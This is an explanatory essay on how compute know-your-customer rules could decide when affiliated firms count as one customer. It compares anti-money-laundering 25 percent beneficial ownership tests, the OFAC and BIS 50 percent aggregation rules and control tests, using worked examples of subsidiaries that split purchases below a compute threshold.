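# Ownership thresholds for counting affiliated firms as one customer for AI compute

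## Why a compute provider must decide which firms are one customer

An ownership threshold is the share of a company that someone must hold before a rule treats the holder and the company as connected. Banks use such thresholds to identify who is behind an account, and exporters use them to check whether a buyer belongs to a sanctioned firm. Accountants use a related test, based on control, to decide which companies' figures go into a parent company's accounts. The same problem now arises in selling compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Several proposals would require sellers to check a customer more closely once its use passes a set amount. A customer that owns several companies could avoid the closer check by splitting its purchases among them, so such a rule works only if it specifies which companies count as one customer.

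### How providers sell compute

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks or months. Building and maintaining data centres for this is impractical for most developers, so they rent. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *GPUaaS contracts capital and compute in the AI infrastructure boom*, describes the usual arrangement, "GPU as a service", in which the customer pays for remote access to high-end chips, through the cloud or on dedicated infrastructure, and a separate provider manages the hardware. Large sellers include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle.

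Providers bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Chip-hours can be converted into the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the measure AI rules mostly use. If a chip sustains 10^15 operations per second (a round figure for illustration), one chip-hour is 3.6 × 10^18 operations, and 10,000 such chips running for 35 days perform about 3 × 10^25. A provider can calculate this from its own invoices, without looking at the customer's code or data.

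Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, built their proposal on that fact. "Know your customer" is the banking practice of verifying who a client is before serving them. Under their proposal, when a customer is on track to exceed a set amount of compute, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). The provider would also record the broad purpose of the work, look into anyone to whom the customer sublets the chips, and keep monitoring use at a high level. Customers well below the threshold would face almost none of these checks. A due diligence tier is a band of use with its own level of checking.

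One reason to tie the depth of the check to the amount of compute is that training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. Egan and Heim accept that it is only rough. Some small models already raise worries about biochemical weapons, and more efficient algorithms will let developers do more with less compute, so governments would have to keep revising the threshold. The other reason is to limit the cost of compliance. A threshold at the level of GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train, would have caught only a handful of models in 2023, and their developers could afford the paperwork. A provider can also cut off rented chips at any moment, which nobody can do with chips already shipped abroad. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) relies on that power and proposes that providers refuse compute above regulatory thresholds to anyone they have not verified.

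### Four subsidiaries under one line

Suppose a rule requires a full check of any customer that buys more than 10^26 operations a year. One company wholly owns four others, each of which signs its own contract and buys 3 × 10^25 operations a year, less than a third of the threshold. A provider that treats each contract as a separate customer won't fully check any of them. If it counts the group as one customer, the total is 4 × 3 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 20% above the threshold, so the full check applies.

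A provider cannot tell from invoices alone whether the four firms are training one model or four. A developer can stop a training run, save the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and resume on other machines, so A could train for its 3 × 10^25 operations and pass the weights to B to continue, and so on through all four firms. If the firms are instead training four unrelated models of modest size, the group total overstates how powerful any one model is.

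US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by splitting their transactions across accounts and days, a practice called "structuring" that is now a crime. Egan and Heim expect compute buyers to do the same. They would make providers responsible for spotting a single entity acting as several customers, which they think most providers already do to enforce their terms of service. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* recommends that the US government also monitor use below the reporting threshold, including for signs of structuring. But nobody can spot a single entity without a definition of one, and a list of each customer's owners doesn't include a rule for when to count customers together.

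The problem is worse if A buys from one provider and B from another, because each provider then sees only part of their combined purchases. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing so. Even if the law allowed it, providers would need a common definition of a customer to know which records to match.

This can happen without bad faith, since groups have subsidiaries for tax or employment reasons, or because they bought a company and never merged it. A counting rule therefore has to work without proof that the customer meant to evade the compute threshold.

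### Owning a firm, controlling it, directing a training run

In a slightly more realistic version of P's group, P owns all of A and B, 60 percent of C, and 30 percent of D. An outside investor owns the other 40 percent of C.

P holds most of the votes in A, B and C, so it is their parent and they are its subsidiaries. The three are sister firms because they share a parent, though none of them owns any part of another. P has only a minority stake in D, meaning less than half. Firms linked by ownership or control are affiliates, but rules differ on whether D would count as an affiliate of P. The answer matters here because A, B and C together use 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the compute threshold, and adding D's 3 × 10^25 puts them over it.

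A percentage alone also doesn't show whether it measures voting rights, which are a say in electing directors and in major decisions, or economic rights, which are a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale. Ordinary shares carry both, but a company can issue shares that carry them in different proportions. Suppose D has 100 shares. Its founder holds 10 with ten votes each, P holds 30 with one vote each, and small funds hold the remaining 60 with one vote each. Of the 190 votes, the founder has 53 percent with only 10 percent of the economic rights, while P has 16 percent with 30 percent of the economic rights.

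So who owns D? Mostly the funds, with P as the largest single holder. The founder controls it, because 53 percent of the votes is enough to elect the board. (If the founder's shares carried one vote each and the funds seldom bothered to vote, P's 30 percent might well carry every meeting. Power of that sort, without a majority of the votes, is de facto control.)

Neither answer settles who directs D's training runs. Directing a training run means choosing what model to train, assigning staff and compute to it, and deciding on its release. If D has signed an agreement under which P's researchers design the model, P's engineers run the job on chips that D rents, and P decides when to release the model, then P directs the run with 16 percent of the votes. Conversely, P could own all of A and leave every technical decision to A's own laboratory. P would still control A, because control is the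 power to direct, even if unused, and a sole owner could step in at any time.

Direction matters most for AI oversight, because whoever directs a run can change or stop it, but it is also the hardest thing for a provider to observe. The provider has a contract, a record of chip-hours and the layout of the cluster. It can ask the customer what the compute is for, but Egan and Heim point out that such statements are hard to verify, and some "confidential compute" services make it technically impossible for the provider to look at the customer's data. Shareholdings are easier to establish, because customers have usually had to document them for their banks. Tests therefore use ownership and control as proxies for direction, and are reliable only to the extent that these proxies show who directs the run.

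### Missed links and false links

A test can go wrong in two ways. The first is a missed link, where firms under the same direction count as separate customers. If P directs D's training and the rule leaves D out, the group stays at 9 × 10^25 and a combined effort of 1.2 × 10^26 goes ahead without the full check. The public bears the risk, and the regulator loses the warning the tier exists to give. A rival that bought the same amount in its own name can also complain that it went through a check P avoided.

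A false link counts independently run firms as one customer. Suppose P is a passive investor in D, and the founder's team makes all of D's decisions. Adding D to the group puts a firm that uses 3 × 10^25 operations through a check meant for customers that use more than three times as much compute. D must disclose details of its owners and plans, and under a strict regime it could lose its chips because of something A did. The error also affects A, B and C, because D's use pushes them over the threshold. The provider pays for checks that find nothing, and the regulator receives reports on customers it has no interest in.

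If a provider counted two competing laboratories as one customer because they shared an investor, either laboratory could also learn something about the other's use by noticing that it was in a higher tier than its own purchases would put it in.

Lowering the ownership percentage at which two firms count as one customer catches some links the provider would have missed, but it also creates more false ones. No percentage eliminates both errors, because a shareholding is only indirect evidence of who directs the work. A firm that is falsely linked to another will know and complain, whereas firms that benefit from a missed link have every reason to keep quiet. This is a reason to tolerate false links when they cause only some extra paperwork, but a much weaker one when they lead to a refusal of service.

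### What US law adds up in late 2026

As of early December 2026, several US statutes and federal rules in force come close to what the example calls for, but none appears both to set tiers of checks that rise with a customer's compute use and to add up its affiliates' use.

California's SB 53, already in force, places duties on developers but not on the firms that sell them compute. According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer, whose annual revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeds $500 million, has heavier duties. The statute combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. The compute count is per model, so it would reach 10^26 if A, B, C and D took turns training the same one,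 though which of them was the developer would be arguable. P might well count as having "initiated the training". The statute defines an affiliate by direct or indirect control and gives no ownership percentage.

New York's RAISE Act has the same compute line and the same revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Unlike California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. That could let New York treat P's four companies as one developer without measuring anyone's shares. Large developers must also file a list of their owners with the state, so a compute provider would not necessarily have it. The list must include everyone who holds 5 percent or more if the company or its ultimate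 parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is privately held, but only holders of 50 percent or more if it is publicly traded.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill with a text dated July, would create two classes of developer by adding up affiliates' revenue and AI spending over three years. The upper class would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. Much of that spending would presumably go on compute, so this bill comes closest of the three to a group total for compute, although it counts dollars.

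Rules aimed at providers have made less progress. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal on foreign cloud customers defined the customer as whoever signs the contract, which would count A, B, C and D as four customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists it as not enacted. The Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise limits on cloud access to controlled chips, was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). One federal rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, does consider a customer's ultimate parent, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes one licensing requirement, with no tiers, for data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

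### Three tests to borrow

A tier rule for compute will therefore have to take its definition of a customer from another field, and three definitions are in wide use. The 25 percent beneficial ownership test, from anti-money-laundering rules, traces a firm's ownership through layers of companies to find any person who owns at least a quarter of it, so two firms that share such an owner could count as one customer. The 50 percent aggregate test, from US sanctions and export controls, adds up restricted parties' stakes in a firm and extends the restrictions to it if they total at least half. The control test, from accounting, groups a parent with every firm it has the power to direct, whatever the size of its stake, and has the parent report them all as one economic unit.

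## The 25 percent beneficial ownership test

A company can hide the person whose money it holds, so a bank has to identify a company's beneficial owners before opening an account for it. The EU definition, reproduced in Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026), includes only natural persons, not companies. Many regulators set the threshold for beneficial ownership at a 25 percent stake.

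### Where the 25 percent figure comes from

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering. Its 2012 recommendations give 25 percent as an example of an ownership threshold, and national regulators adopted the figure, including the US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering. FinCEN published its customer due diligence rule on 11 May 2016 and gave banks, brokers and mutual funds until 11 May 2018 to comply. The current text in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*) covers each individual who directly or indirectly owns "25 percent or more of the equity interests" of the customer.

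Some commenters had asked for a 10 percent threshold because owners could too easily arrange their stakes to stay below 25. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) accepted that a lower threshold would be harder to evade but rejected it because of the cost. Lowering it to 10 percent would raise the largest number of people a bank might have to check for one company from five (four owners and a manager) to eleven (ten owners and a manager). FinCEN also wanted to match the threshold in the FATF standard, in EU member states, and in US tax agreements with more than 110 other jurisdictions. Neither reason depends on how much influence a 25 percent holder has over a company, which is what a compute provider would want to know.

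Banks may choose a lower threshold for riskier customers, but FinCEN does not require one. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) adds that a bank may reasonably conclude that identifying more owners would not reduce the risk, and monitor the account more closely instead.

The EU's new rules, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), take effect on 10 July 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. Article 52, in Better Regulation's *Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024), sets the threshold at "25 % or more" of the shares, voting rights or other ownership interest, including rights to a share of profits. The older EU wording, which the law firm William Fry still uses in its summary, set it at 25 percent plus one share for a direct holding and more than 25 percent for an indirect one. If four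 partners hold 25 percent of a company each, all four are beneficial owners under the new wording, but none are under the old. The European Commission can lower the threshold to 15 percent or less for companies with a high risk of money laundering, according to William Fry.

### Owners and managers

The US rule has two prongs. The ownership prong covers everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company. The control prong requires the company to name one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as its chief executive, finance chief or treasurer.

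In FinCEN's example, five siblings own a company in equal shares. Each has 20 percent, so the bank identifies no one under the ownership prong. Under the control prong it identifies Benton, because he is president and the only sibling who manages the company. FinCEN argued that without the control prong, a company could hide its owners by keeping each of them below 25 percent. The control prong ensures that the bank has at least one real person on file whom investigators can question.

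The US control prong requires a company to name one manager, and the company can choose any senior officer. A bank needs little more than that, but a compute provider needs to know who can tell the company what to do. The control prong doesn't identify that person, because it doesn't show who could replace the manager.

The US test can miss the founder of Firm D, who has 53 percent of the votes but only 10 percent of the shares. The ownership prong measures equity, so the founder falls far short of 25 percent, and D could satisfy the control prong by naming its treasurer. The EU regulation would identify the founder because Article 52 counts voting rights as well as shares. Article 51, *Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities*, also requires companies to be checked separately for people who control them by other means, whether or not anyone has a large enough stake.

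The EU defines control broadly. Article 53, *Beneficial ownership through control*, describes it as the possibility to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions within the company. If P directed D's training under an agreement, as in the earlier example, whoever controlled P might well meet that description, but a provider would have to read the agreement to find out.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud customers, discussed below, used a third wording. It counted anyone who "exercises substantial control" over the customer, not just one person.

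### Multiplying stakes along a chain

Under both the US and EU rules, a bank calculates a person's indirect share of a customer by multiplying the ownership percentages along the chain. If a holding company owns 50 percent of the customer, someone who owns 60 percent of the holding company indirectly owns 0.60 × 0.50 = 30 percent of the customer and meets the 25 percent test. Someone who owns 45 percent of the holding company indirectly owns 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5 percent and does not.

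A person's total stake is the sum of their stakes through each ownership chain. In FinCEN's example, companies A and B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60 percent of A, which gives him 30 percent of the customer. Betty owns the other 40 percent of A and a third of B, so she has 20 percent through A and 16⅔ percent through B, or 36⅔ percent in total. Carl and Diane each own a third of B, which gives each of them 16⅔ percent of the customer, so neither meets the 25 percent threshold.

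Multiplying ownership percentages through a chain of companies is a sensible way to calculate an owner's share of the profits but a poor way to determine who is in charge, because the owner's share shrinks at every layer even when their control does not. Suppose a founder owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a second one, which owns 60 percent of an AI developer. The founder can elect the board at the top and, through it, the boards below. But the founder's indirect stake is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent, which is below 25 percent, so the founder does not meet the ownership prong of the US rule.

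Article 54 of the EU regulation covers some of these cases, where control and ownership are at different layers of a chain. If someone owns 60 percent of P, and P owns 30 percent of D, multiplying the stakes gives only 18 percent. That person still counts as D's beneficial owner because they control P, and P's own stake in D is large enough.

The customer, not the bank, works out who meets the 25 percent threshold. FinCEN lets banks rely on the customer's statement unless they know of facts that cast doubt on it. Banks must verify that the people named exist, but not that they own the reported shares. FinCEN accepted that banks generally had no other source to check ownership against. Ownership registers could provide one where they exist and are accurate. FinCEN also described the information as a snapshot from when the account opens, updated only if the bank learns of something relevant.

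Since a FinCEN relief order of 13 February 2026, banks don't have to identify a company's owners again for each new account. They must ask when the company opens its first account, when they have reason to doubt the earlier answer, or when their own risk procedures call for it. That may be enough for a family business whose owners rarely change. But if an AI developer sells new shares every few months, an investor's stake could cross 25 percent in either direction several times while the developer's compute provider still had the original list of owners.

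### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed applying a version of this test to cloud computing. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have covered US sellers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. It defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over a customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of its ownership interests. The bureau did not define substantial control and asked the public what it should mean.

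The proposal used beneficial ownership to find out whether a foreign person was behind an account. A provider would first have established whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, and if they were, it would have had no further duties. If any of them was foreign, the provider would have had to record names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses used to run the account, verify the person's identity, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. Customers would have had to report new beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign person was training a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks.

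Because each contract counted as a separate customer, a person who owned both A and B would have appeared in two files, and the proposal did not require the provider to compare them.

The bureau received nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers*. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small or medium-sized companies, objected that under the proposal providers could not establish how many beneficial owners a US company had without demanding non-public ownership records every time. It also objected that the proposal did not assure providers that they could rely on the customer's answer, as banks can. Because civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, the coalition expected providers to collect far more information than they needed.

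Commerce and the coalition also disagreed widely on cost. Commerce estimated 20 minutes and $39 for each customer check. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each review. The figures are not quite comparable, since a bank's review also covers the nature of the client's business and the activity to expect on the account. Still, 20 minutes would be little time to check a customer with three layers of holding companies in different countries. Commerce's estimate of the total cost ran from $270,672 to $171.7 million, partly because it did not know whether the rule would apply to 25 firms or 1,837.

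BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies including Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, complained that providers would have to search for the owners of every customer, regardless of its size or whether it was publicly traded. It wanted the separate duty to report AI training to apply only above a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations, and to fall on customers rather than providers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) argued that collecting personal data on all customers and their owners would conflict with privacy law, and that malicious users would get around the checks with stolen identities. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, rejected the comparison with banking because banks work under worldwide agreements on identity checks and cloud providers have no similar agreements.

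Most of these objections concern the number of customers involved, so they are much weaker against a rule for large AI training runs, which few customers are big enough to carry out. But a provider cannot wait until a customer reaches the threshold before asking who owns it. In the previous section's example, four subsidiaries bought 3 × 10^25 operations each, and none would have had to disclose its owners. A lower threshold for collecting ownership information, such as 10^25 operations, would cover all four without affecting ordinary cloud customers. A group would then need at least eleven separate firms to buy 10^26 operations without being asked about ownership.

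The objection about relying on what customers report is harder to answer, because a large customer has more at stake and so more reason to describe its ownership in whatever way keeps it in a lower tier.

The proposal never became a rule. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, the one on AI, in January 2025.

### From shared owners to a single customer

To use the test for counting compute, a regulator would have to add a step that bank rules don't contain. The obvious step is to count two firms as one customer if the same person is a beneficial owner of both.

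US anti-money-laundering rules sometimes require banks to combine the transactions of affiliated firms, but the 25 percent threshold doesn't determine when. For the $10,000 cash-reporting limit, banks have to add up transactions that they know are by or for the same person. FinCEN tells them to generally treat companies as separate from their owners and from each other, and to combine their transactions only if the companies are not run independently, for example because they share employees and repeatedly pay each other's expenses. If an owner deposits $5,000 in cash in a personal account and $6,000 in the account of a company run that way, the bank has to report $11,000. If the company is run independently, the bank doesn't have to report the deposits, even if the depositor owns the whole company.

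A compute provider could look for similar signs. It can't see its customers' payrolls, but it may notice that two accounts share a payment source or that the same engineers administer both. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to record foreign customers' payment details and internet addresses anyway. Such evidence is a more direct sign of who directs a training run than any shareholding, although a careful group could avoid leaving it.

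A more basic problem with grouping firms by shared beneficial owner is that the owners have to be people. Suppose a public company owns 27 percent of an AI developer, and none of the company's shareholders holds more than a few percent of it. A person would need about 93 percent of the company (25 ÷ 27) to own 25 percent of the developer through it, so the company's stake has no beneficial owner under the 25 percent test. The US rule reaches the same result directly by not requiring any individual to be named for a stake held by a company listed on a US exchange.

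The same thing happens with subsidiaries. If P owns all of A and B but has no large shareholder, no individual owns 25 percent of either one. The test would count A and B as unrelated firms, even though P could merge them at any time. A and B may not have to name anyone under the bank rule, which exempts US companies that are at least 51 percent owned by a US-listed company. The exemption makes sense for banks, because they can look up a listed company's ownership elsewhere and are unlikely to find a money launderer behind its subsidiaries. A compute rule with the same exemption would leave out some of the largest buyers.

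Even if P had a large individual shareholder, the test would link only some of its affiliates. If P's founder owned 26 percent of P, the founder would have 26 percent of A and of B, 15.6 percent of C and 7.8 percent of D. The test would link A and B, for a total of 6 × 10^25 operations, but leave out C, in which P has a 60 percent majority.

The control prong could fill this gap only if A and B named the same manager. Each can name a different officer, and a group that wanted to stay below a compute threshold would do so. The test could also link unrelated companies. When a trust holds 25 percent or more of a company, the US rule treats the trustee as the beneficial owner, so companies held by trusts for unrelated families could be linked because they share a professional trustee.

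### Counting companies as owners

The natural fix is to count companies as owners too. P would then be an owner of A, B, C and D, and the four firms' operations would be added together for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, as they should be if P directs them. There is precedent for counting owners this way. FinCEN considered requiring the Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies in financial transactions, and noted that the bodies that issue it accept owners that are not natural persons. Those bodies use a threshold of 50 percent rather than 25.

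The choice of threshold matters because many companies and funds own a quarter of a business they do not run. Suppose an investment fund owns 25 percent of each of two competing AI developers, X and Y. Each company's founders hold at least half of its shares and make all the decisions. X uses 6 × 10^25 operations a year and Y uses 5 × 10^25. Both are under 10^26 when counted separately, but if the fund's stakes cause them to be counted together, they reach 1.1 × 10^26 and both face the full check. In the earlier example, the outside investor with 40 percent of C would likewise link C to every other firm in which it held a quarter.

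A regulator would also have to decide whether to multiply stakes along chains of companies. If it does, the problem of the founder with three 60 percent stakes remains. If it instead treats each 25 percent stake as a full link, a company can be linked to a firm three steps away in which it holds only 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.6 percent.

### Overlapping groups

The relation "shares an owner with" is also awkward because it is not transitive. X can share an owner with Y, and Y with Z, even though X and Z have no owner in common.

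In the earlier example of X and Y, suppose a second investor owns 25 percent of Y and 25 percent of Z, a third developer that uses 4 × 10^25 operations. X and Y then share the fund as an owner, and Y and Z share the second investor, but X and Z have no owner in common. How many customers should the three developers count as?

One answer is to follow the links and treat all three as a single customer with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. This is simple to apply, but it subjects Z to the full check because of X, a firm with which Z shares no owner. A group can also grow without its members doing anything. If the second investor bought 25 percent of a fourth developer, X's group would grow even though that investor holds no shares in X. In an industry where the same investors back many firms, a few such purchases could join most of the large developers into one "customer".

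The provider could also keep a separate total for each owner. The fund's total is X plus Y, or 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The second investor's total is Y plus Z, or 9 × 10^25, which is under it. X and Y get the full check and Z does not. Y belongs to two groups, but that causes no difficulty if the provider applies the higher of the two tiers. A firm can have at most four owners with 25 percent each, so no firm would belong to more than four groups.

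Counting by owner seems clearly better, but it still groups X with Y merely because a passive fund invested in both. It also treats the fund and the second investor as unrelated. If the two had agreed to run all three developers together, neither investor's total would include the combined 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

The overlap disappears only if the threshold is above 50 percent, because a company cannot have two majority owners. If the test is instead ownership of 50 percent or more, the overlap remains only when two owners each hold exactly half of a company.

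## The 50 percent aggregate test in sanctions and export controls

The 50 percent test in US sanctions and export controls counts both companies and people as owners, while the 25 percent test counts only people. But a compute provider has a broader problem to solve. The government has already named the people and companies it wants to restrict, and it uses the test only to determine which other firms the restrictions cover.

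### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze, or "block". A listed person could get around this by holding assets through an unlisted company, so OFAC extends the block to companies that listed people own.

The first version of the rule, OFAC's *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (February 2008), blocked any company in which one blocked person had "a 50% or greater interest", directly or indirectly. According to Pillsbury's *OFAC makes important update to ownership control guidance*, OFAC did not then combine the stakes of different owners, so a company could keep trading with Americans even if two blocked partners each owned 49 percent of it. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* closed that gap on 13 August 2014 by counting stakes "individually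 or in the aggregate". The two partners' stakes now add up to 98 percent, so their company is blocked.

OFAC adds up blocked persons' stakes whether or not they know each other or vote together, because it considers blocked persons who together own at least half of a company to have an interest in everything the company owns. Coordination matters a great deal for compute, though, because two investors who have never spoken do not direct a training run together.

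The rule measures ownership, not control. Americans may generally deal with a company that a blocked person controls but owns less than half of, though OFAC advises caution because it may list the company later. A few sanctions programmes (the guidance mentions Cuba and Sudan) also cover control. The guidance doesn't mention voting rights, so the founder of Firm D, who has 53 percent of the votes but 10 percent of the shares, would probably fall outside the rule.

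### Attribution one tier at a time

The 2008 guidance used the words "directly or indirectly" without explaining how to treat a chain of companies. Export Law Blog's *That Depends on What the Definition of 50 Percent Is* (2009) assumed that the stakes should be multiplied. On that reading, a blocked person who owned 51 percent of a company that owned 51 percent of a bank's customer had an indirect stake of 26 percent, and the customer appeared to fall outside the rule even though the blocked person controlled it. A commenter who signed as "Ex-OFAC" replied that the 26 percent figure did not matter, because the blocked person could control each company in turn.

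The 2014 guidance leads to the commenter's result. If blocked persons own half of a company, that company "is itself considered to be a blocked person", so its entire stake in any other company counts as a blocked person's holding.

Suppose a blocked person owns 50 percent of F1, F1 owns 50 percent of F2, and F2 owns 50 percent of F3. OFAC treats F1 as blocked because it meets the threshold. F1's stake in F2 then counts as a blocked person's stake, so F2 is also blocked, and F3 is blocked for the same reason. The original blocked person is entitled to only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent of F3's profits.

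Suppose the same person owns 49 percent of F1, which owns all of F2, which owns all of F3. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that because F1 falls short of the threshold, OFAC disregards its holdings instead of attributing 49 percent of them to the blocked person. F2 and F3 are free to trade, although the blocked person is entitled to 49 percent of F3's profits, nearly four times as much as in the first chain.

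The table compares this method with multiplication, which the 25 percent test uses. The second row shows the founder with three 60 percent stakes from the previous section, and the last row shows another example from the Export Law Blog.

| The owner's holdings | Share of the last firm, by multiplying | At least 25 percent? | Linked tier by tier at 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of F1, which owns 50% of F2, which owns 50% of F3 | 12.5% | No | Yes |
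| 60% of F1, which owns 60% of F2, which owns 60% of F3 | 21.6% | No | Yes |
| 51% of F1, which owns 51% of F2 | 26% | Yes | Yes |
| 49% of F1, which owns 100% of F2, which owns 100% of F3 | 49% | Yes | No |
| 100% of a firm that owns 40% of F, and 40% of a firm that owns the other 60% of F | 64% | Yes | No |

Tier-by-tier attribution identifies who controls a firm better than multiplying the stakes does. It links the founder to the last firm through three successive 60 percent stakes, a link that multiplication misses. In the last row, the owner has nearly two thirds of the profits but can be outvoted in F, because someone else controls the firm that holds the 60 percent stake.

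The first row is less convincing. Someone who owns exactly half of a company can block its decisions but cannot force any through if a single rival holds the other half. In a chain of three 50 percent stakes, the person at the top may not be able to direct any of the firms.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which made the 2024 cloud proposal, keeps a separate list, the Entity List, of foreign organisations it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled American goods and technology, and BIS refuses nearly all applications to supply some of them.

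Until September 2025, BIS applied the list under a "legally distinct" standard. The restrictions on a listed company covered its branches, which are legally part of the company, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. For nearly all entries, the restrictions also did not cover offices in other countries. The Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company, for example, was not covered unless BIS listed the office or an exporter knew that the goods were for the parent. BIS worried that a listed company could set up a new company and buy through it. The bureau then had to find each new company and publish another rule to list it. Counting each compute contract as a separate customer, as the 2024 cloud proposal would have done, has the same weakness.

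BIS replaced the standard with the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) and effective 29 September. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign firm at least 50 percent owned by listed entities, directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate. BIS applied the same test to its list of military end users and to some of the people on OFAC's list. The rule did not cover American subsidiaries of listed companies.

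BIS gave an example with two listed owners. Company A needs a licence for everything subject to US export rules, and BIS presumes it will refuse. Company B needs one only for items on a narrower control list, and BIS decides case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. Together they own exactly half, so the restrictions apply to C. Under what BIS calls the rule of most restrictiveness, C gets A's stricter terms, and would get the same terms if A held the 15 percent and B the 35. C owns half of Company D, so D gets A's terms as well, although A's and B's combined economic share of D is only 25 percent.

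A compute rule would apply the same principle if it gave a firm in two groups the higher of the groups' tiers, as suggested earlier for Y. But a small stake could then decide the firm's tier. If a top-tier developer owned 15 percent of a start-up and a small firm owned 35 percent, a rule that added those stakes would put the start-up in the top tier, even if the small firm ran it.

BIS gave two main reasons for choosing 50 percent. Exporters already checked their customers against OFAC's 50 percent rule, so a different threshold would have cost them more. A committee of government departments could also still list individual firms below the threshold if it had specific grounds for concern. BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign, and it invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower. Neither BIS's reasons nor FinCEN's reasons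 for choosing 25 percent concern how large a stake someone needs in order to direct a company.

### When the exporter cannot find out

Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter who knew that a listed entity owned part of a buyer had to find out how much. An exporter who could not find out had to treat the buyer as over the threshold and apply for a licence unless an exception applied. BIS could penalise an exporter who unknowingly sold to a restricted firm, and official lists would no longer name every restricted firm. BIS expected 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. Those figures leave out the ownership checks, which exporters would have to make on many buyers that turned out to be unrestricted.

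A compute rule could treat missing information the same way. If a provider knew that P owned part of D but D would not disclose the percentage, the provider would count D with P until D produced its share register. This puts the burden on the firm that has the documents and removes the advantage of keeping them private. It would be harsh on D if P's stake were small and D had agreed to keep its investors confidential, but D could resolve this by giving the provider the figure.

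The Affiliates Rule also let a firm that was restricted only because of its owners ask the committee to exclude it. The committee could agree if it saw no significant risk that goods would pass to the listed owner. In a compute rule, the corresponding question would be whether the owner has any say over the firm's training runs.

### The suspension of the Affiliates Rule

The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal, after President Trump and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025). BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the rule to return automatically a year later. On 9 November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed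 its return to 10 January 2027. On the same day, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

In December 2026 the "legally distinct" standard applies again to the Entity List, while OFAC's 50 percent rule remains in force for sanctions. The two governments agreed to the suspension in trade talks, so it is weak evidence against the test. BIS has yet to consider the public comments on the rule, including any on a lower threshold. The rule was also in force for only six weeks, with a temporary licence covering many sales throughout, which was too short a period to show whether listed companies would restructure to get below 50 percent.

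### Adding control to ownership

British sanctions apply both an ownership test and a control test. According to Steptoe's *OFAC and OFSI publish first joint sanctions compliance guide*, the British ownership threshold is "more than 50%", while OFAC's is "50 percent or more", and the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), OFAC's British counterpart, generally does not add together the stakes of different sanctioned persons. A firm in which two sanctioned partners each own 49 percent would therefore fall outside the British ownership test, as it did the American one before 2014, and the British government would have to rely on the control test.

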